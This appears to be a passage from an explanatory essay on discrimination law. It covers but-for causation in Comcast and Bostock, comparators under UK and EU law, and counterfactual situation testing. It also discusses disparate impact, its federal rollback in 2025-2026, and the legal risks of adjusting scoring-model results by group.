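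The Supreme Court extended the but-for test in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) to an 1866 statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. A Black-owned television company sued because Comcast had refused to carry its channels, and Comcast blamed low demand and limited bandwidth. An appeals court had let the case proceed because race might have played some role in the refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously required the company to allege, and eventually prove, that it would not have lost its right but for race.

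An employee can win more easily under Title VII. Since 1991, it has been enough to prove that race or sex was a motivating factor in the employer's decision, although the employer owes no damages if it shows that it would have made the same decision anyway.

### What stays fixed in Bostock

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) shows that the result of the but-for test depends on what stays the same. A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay is discrimination because of sex. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion described the test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But changing the sex of a man who is attracted to men gives a woman attracted to men if the attraction to men stays the same, and a woman attracted to women if being gay stays the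 same.

| What stays the same | The employee after the change | What an employer who fires gay staff would do |
|---|---|---|
| Being attracted to men | A woman attracted to men | Keep her |
| Being attracted to one's own sex | A woman attracted to women | Fire her |

The majority compared the man and woman in the top row and found discrimination. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two differ in sexual orientation as well as sex, so comparing them can't show that sex was the reason. "Attracted to men" and "attracted to his own sex" both describe the man, but once we change his sex, they describe different people.

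The majority answered that an employer who also fires lesbians has discriminated twice, because it can't apply its policy to anyone without considering that person's sex. Cases on interracial marriage support this, since courts have held that an employer discriminates by race if it fires a white man for marrying a Black woman. If we change his race but keep him married to someone of another race, he is still fired, so the comparison shows no discrimination, which is surely wrong. The majority therefore seems to have made the better choice, but it needed a view about which policies count as sex discrimination, and the but-for test doesn't provide one.

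### Comparators in British and EU law

British and EU law make the comparison explicit. Under section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, A discriminates directly against B if, because of a protected characteristic, A treats B less favourably than A "treats or would treat others". "Treats" covers an actual comparator, such as a colleague who got the promotion, while "would treat" allows a hypothetical one, so a woman can bring a claim even if no man has ever held her job. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality similarly compares the complainant's treatment with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation".

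Section 23 of the British Act requires no material difference between the circumstances of the two cases. If the group 1 applicant compared herself with a group 0 applicant who scored 80, the college would say the 10-point gap is a material difference. So a claim of direct discrimination usually compares people with the same record, even when one of them is imaginary.

For disability, the relevant circumstances include a person's abilities. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of a blind woman whom an employer rejects because it wrongly assumes that blind people can't use computers. Her comparator is someone who isn't blind and is equally able to do the job.

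Some provisions don't require a comparator. Under section 18, an employer discriminates if it treats a woman unfavourably because of her pregnancy, so a tribunal doesn't have to decide whether the pregnant job applicant's male counterpart would also need six months of leave. Section 15 covers unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, such as absence from work. An employer can defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known, or that the treatment was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Section 15 therefore protects people against some uses of downstream features without requiring anyone to calculate what those features would have been without the disability.

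### Two ways to choose a comparator

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, argue that choosing a comparator is a problem of causal modelling. In their example, a university grants tenure based on the number of papers published. It refuses tenure to Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, but grants it to Vincent, who has 18. Clara is a mother, and research suggests that motherhood reduces academic publication more than fatherhood does.

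Mike is what they call a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator. If x stands for a person's other features, a for the protected attribute and d for a measure of distance, Mike qualifies because

d(x_Clara, x_Mike) ≤ ε and a_Clara ≠ a_Mike,

where ε is the largest difference that the analyst will accept. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes") comparator, someone who resembles Clara as she would have been without the attribute's effects on her other features. He qualifies only if those effects cost her about six papers. Clara's claim fails beside Mike and succeeds beside Vincent.

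Alvarez and Ruggieri say in this paper that neither comparator is better. In the longer paper on their testing method, they clearly prefer the adjusted one when the attribute is a social construct. But a British tribunal hearing a direct discrimination claim would probably reject Vincent as a comparator, because six extra papers look like a material difference. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method for *indirect* discrimination in EU law, where a neutral requirement puts a group at a disadvantage.

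### Counterfactual situation testing

Ordinary situation testing finds the people in each group who are most similar to the complainant and compares refusal rates between the two sets. Alvarez and Ruggieri start the search in the other group from a different point. They illustrate the method with 5,000 simulated loan applicants, among whom being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and also lowers bank balance. The bank ignores gender and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. It approves about 39 percent of women and 61 percent of men.

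For each woman, the method has five steps.

1. Use a causal model to compute her record as a man. A woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, for example, becomes a man with $50,796 and $13,852.
2. Find the k women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to the *computed* record.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate, p_t, from the women's, p_c. A difference above a chosen threshold, zero in these experiments, marks a potential case of discrimination.
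5. Check whether chance could explain the difference, by computing a lower limit for it:

(p_c − p_t) − 1.645 × √{[p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k}.

If the bank refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and none of the 15 nearest men, the difference in refusal rates is 0.60 and its lower limit is about 0.39. The case is statistically significant because the lower limit is above zero.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in step 3, where it looks for men whose records are close to the woman's actual record. The table shows how many of the 1,712 women each method identified as potential cases.

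| People in each group (k) | Counterfactual situation testing | Ordinary situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 288 (16.8%) | 55 (3.2%) |
| 30 | 313 (18.3%) | 65 (3.8%) |
| 50 | 342 (20.0%) | 84 (5.0%) |
| 100 | 395 (23.1%) | 107 (6.3%) |
| 250 | 534 (31.2%) | 204 (11.9%) |

With 15 people in each group, the new method flagged all 55 cases that the ordinary method flagged, plus 233 more. For those 233 women, the bank refused 92 percent of the nearest women and 99 percent of the men with similar records, so the ordinary method did not flag these cases. But the bank refused only 5 percent of the men whose records were close to the computed ones.

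One would expect this result, because the researchers built the disadvantage into the data and gave their method the right causal structure. With a real bank, the additional cases would be only as credible as the causal model. A woman also doesn't necessarily have a case just because her computed record as a man is better than her actual one. The woman with a salary of $35,000, for example, would have fallen far short of the bank's threshold as a man too.

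The method also identifies some women who seem to have no complaint, because the bank apparently approved their loans. In the simulation, 376 women were refused loans that they would have got as men. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterpart in their respective groups, the method found 420 cases at k = 15 and 557 at k = 250. They attribute the extra cases to borderline applicants, where the bank refuses both the woman and her counterpart but approves most of the men similar to him. But for five of the extra women they list at k = 15, the bank approved every man in the comparison, including the counterpart. Any of these women whom the bank refused would have been among the 376, so it must have approved all five.

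They extend the method to people with two protected attributes. A non-white woman might face no disadvantage compared with men in general or with white people in general, yet face one as a non-white woman. They find that testing each attribute separately misses such cases, and note that legal scholars have criticised EU law for recognising discrimination only on single grounds.

As k grows, the comparison comes to include most of the bank's applicants and the result approaches the overall gap between women and men, so it provides little information about the particular complainant.

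### Disparate impact

American law has a separate doctrine for comparing whole groups. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that excludes a larger share of one group than another, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests, which excluded a larger share of Black workers than white workers, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

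Suppose an employer used the admissions test with a cutoff of 75. With the earlier averages, 6.7 percent of group 1 and 30.9 percent of group 0 would pass. Group 1's rate is 22 percent of group 0's, well below the 80 percent that federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a rough threshold for adverse impact.

A claim under Title VII then has three steps, as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

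1. The workers show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

None of this requires a group 0 applicant with the same score or a calculation of what anyone would have scored in group 0. The workers have to prove that the test caused the gap in hiring, but they don't have to explain why the groups' scores differ.

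The reason for the gap can still decide the case. If bad schooling lowers test scores but not ability, the test underestimates group 1, and a test that depends less on schooling could select equally good workers with a smaller gap. Workers in group 1 would then have a strong argument at the third step. If bad schooling lowers ability itself, the employer could show that it needs what the test measures, and would probably win.

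British and EU law call the equivalent doctrine indirect discrimination. If a neutral requirement puts a group at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to justify it. In Britain, the employer must show that the requirement is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### Disparate impact since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*, but agencies have carried out much of this one.

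The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its own rules in January 2026. If it does, courts would have to decide when disparate impact claims succeed, without guidance from the regulations, as Lehman explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the "effects test" in lending with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Education Department rescinded its rule the same month and will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has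 also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The most detailed argument against the doctrine came on 9 June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government legal advice. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will consider race to avoid such results. It would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

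This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the workers won even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was a serious risk of intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company's history, but the Supreme Court said in *Griggs* that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The opinion has better support in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision in which the Supreme Court read another civil rights statute as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court might well read Title VII the same way, but it hasn't yet.

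For now the doctrine survives outside the federal agencies. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce existing civil rights protections (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the lending rule, according to a press release from one of the groups representing them (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

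The 1978 guidelines may not last much longer. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Adjusting a model's scores

Suppose an American employer screens job applicants with a model that follows Rule 1. People with equal records get equal scores, but group 1 applicants would have scored higher had they been in group 0. The employer is fairly safe from a claim of disparate treatment, the American term for intentional discrimination, unless it chose the model in order to exclude group 1. It could still face a disparate-impact claim from workers or a state, and its best defence would be evidence that the scores predict job performance. The federal government's change of position doesn't remove that risk. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports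 that former EEOC leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion itself a risk to employers.

Rule 2 reverses the results of the two comparisons and carries much more legal risk for the employer. If the groups are races or sexes, adding 10 points for group 1 probably violates a provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust the results of employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for adjustments that make the scores more accurate.

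The group 0 applicant who scored 70 would also have a straightforward claim under the but-for test, because he would have received 80 in group 1 with everything else unchanged. The employer could reply that worse schools would have lowered his score in group 1 and cancelled out the bonus. That reply is correct in the causal model, but it assumes that his schooling changes along with his group, and the formula in *Carson* keeps everything else the same.

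Fear of a disparate-impact suit is a weak defence against a claim of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Employers also lost some official support for voluntary measures on 30 June 2026, when the EEOC withdrew decades-old guidance on affirmative action plans, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

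Lenders and colleges face similar limits. The 2026 lending rule also bars some programmes that offer credit on special terms to disadvantaged groups. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, but colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life. A college could therefore count what the group 1 applicant achieved at a bad school in her favour, but could not give her a fixed bonus for her race.

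In Britain, Rule 2 would normally be direct discrimination against group 0, which an employer can't justify if the characteristic is race or sex. Disability is different because the Equality Act allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably than others and requires them to make reasonable adjustments. American law also requires reasonable accommodation. If a disability lowers someone's test score without affecting the skill the test is meant to measure, an employer may have to correct for that effect.

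An employer that wants to narrow a racial gap without adjusting scores by race could look for another test that is equally accurate and has less impact. The third step of a disparate-impact claim gives it a reason to do so, and *Ricci* allows employers to consider how to make a test fair to all groups before they use it. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps the third step, but it regards even a neutral policy as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could then be liable for refusing a better test, or for adopting it for that purpose.

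The college could instead correct for the cause of the disadvantage by adding 10 points for anyone who went to one of the worse schools, whatever their group. A dispute over a similar policy in Montgomery County, Maryland, is now before the Supreme Court. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that pupils' test scores determine whether they can enter a lottery for places at selective schools, and that pupils from richer schools need higher scores. A group of parents says the policy is designed to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American children. The district calls it a colour-blind lottery. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

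The Court will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. If the group does not have to show such harm, more people could sue over corrections based on schools or neighbourhoods, although they would still have to prove intent.
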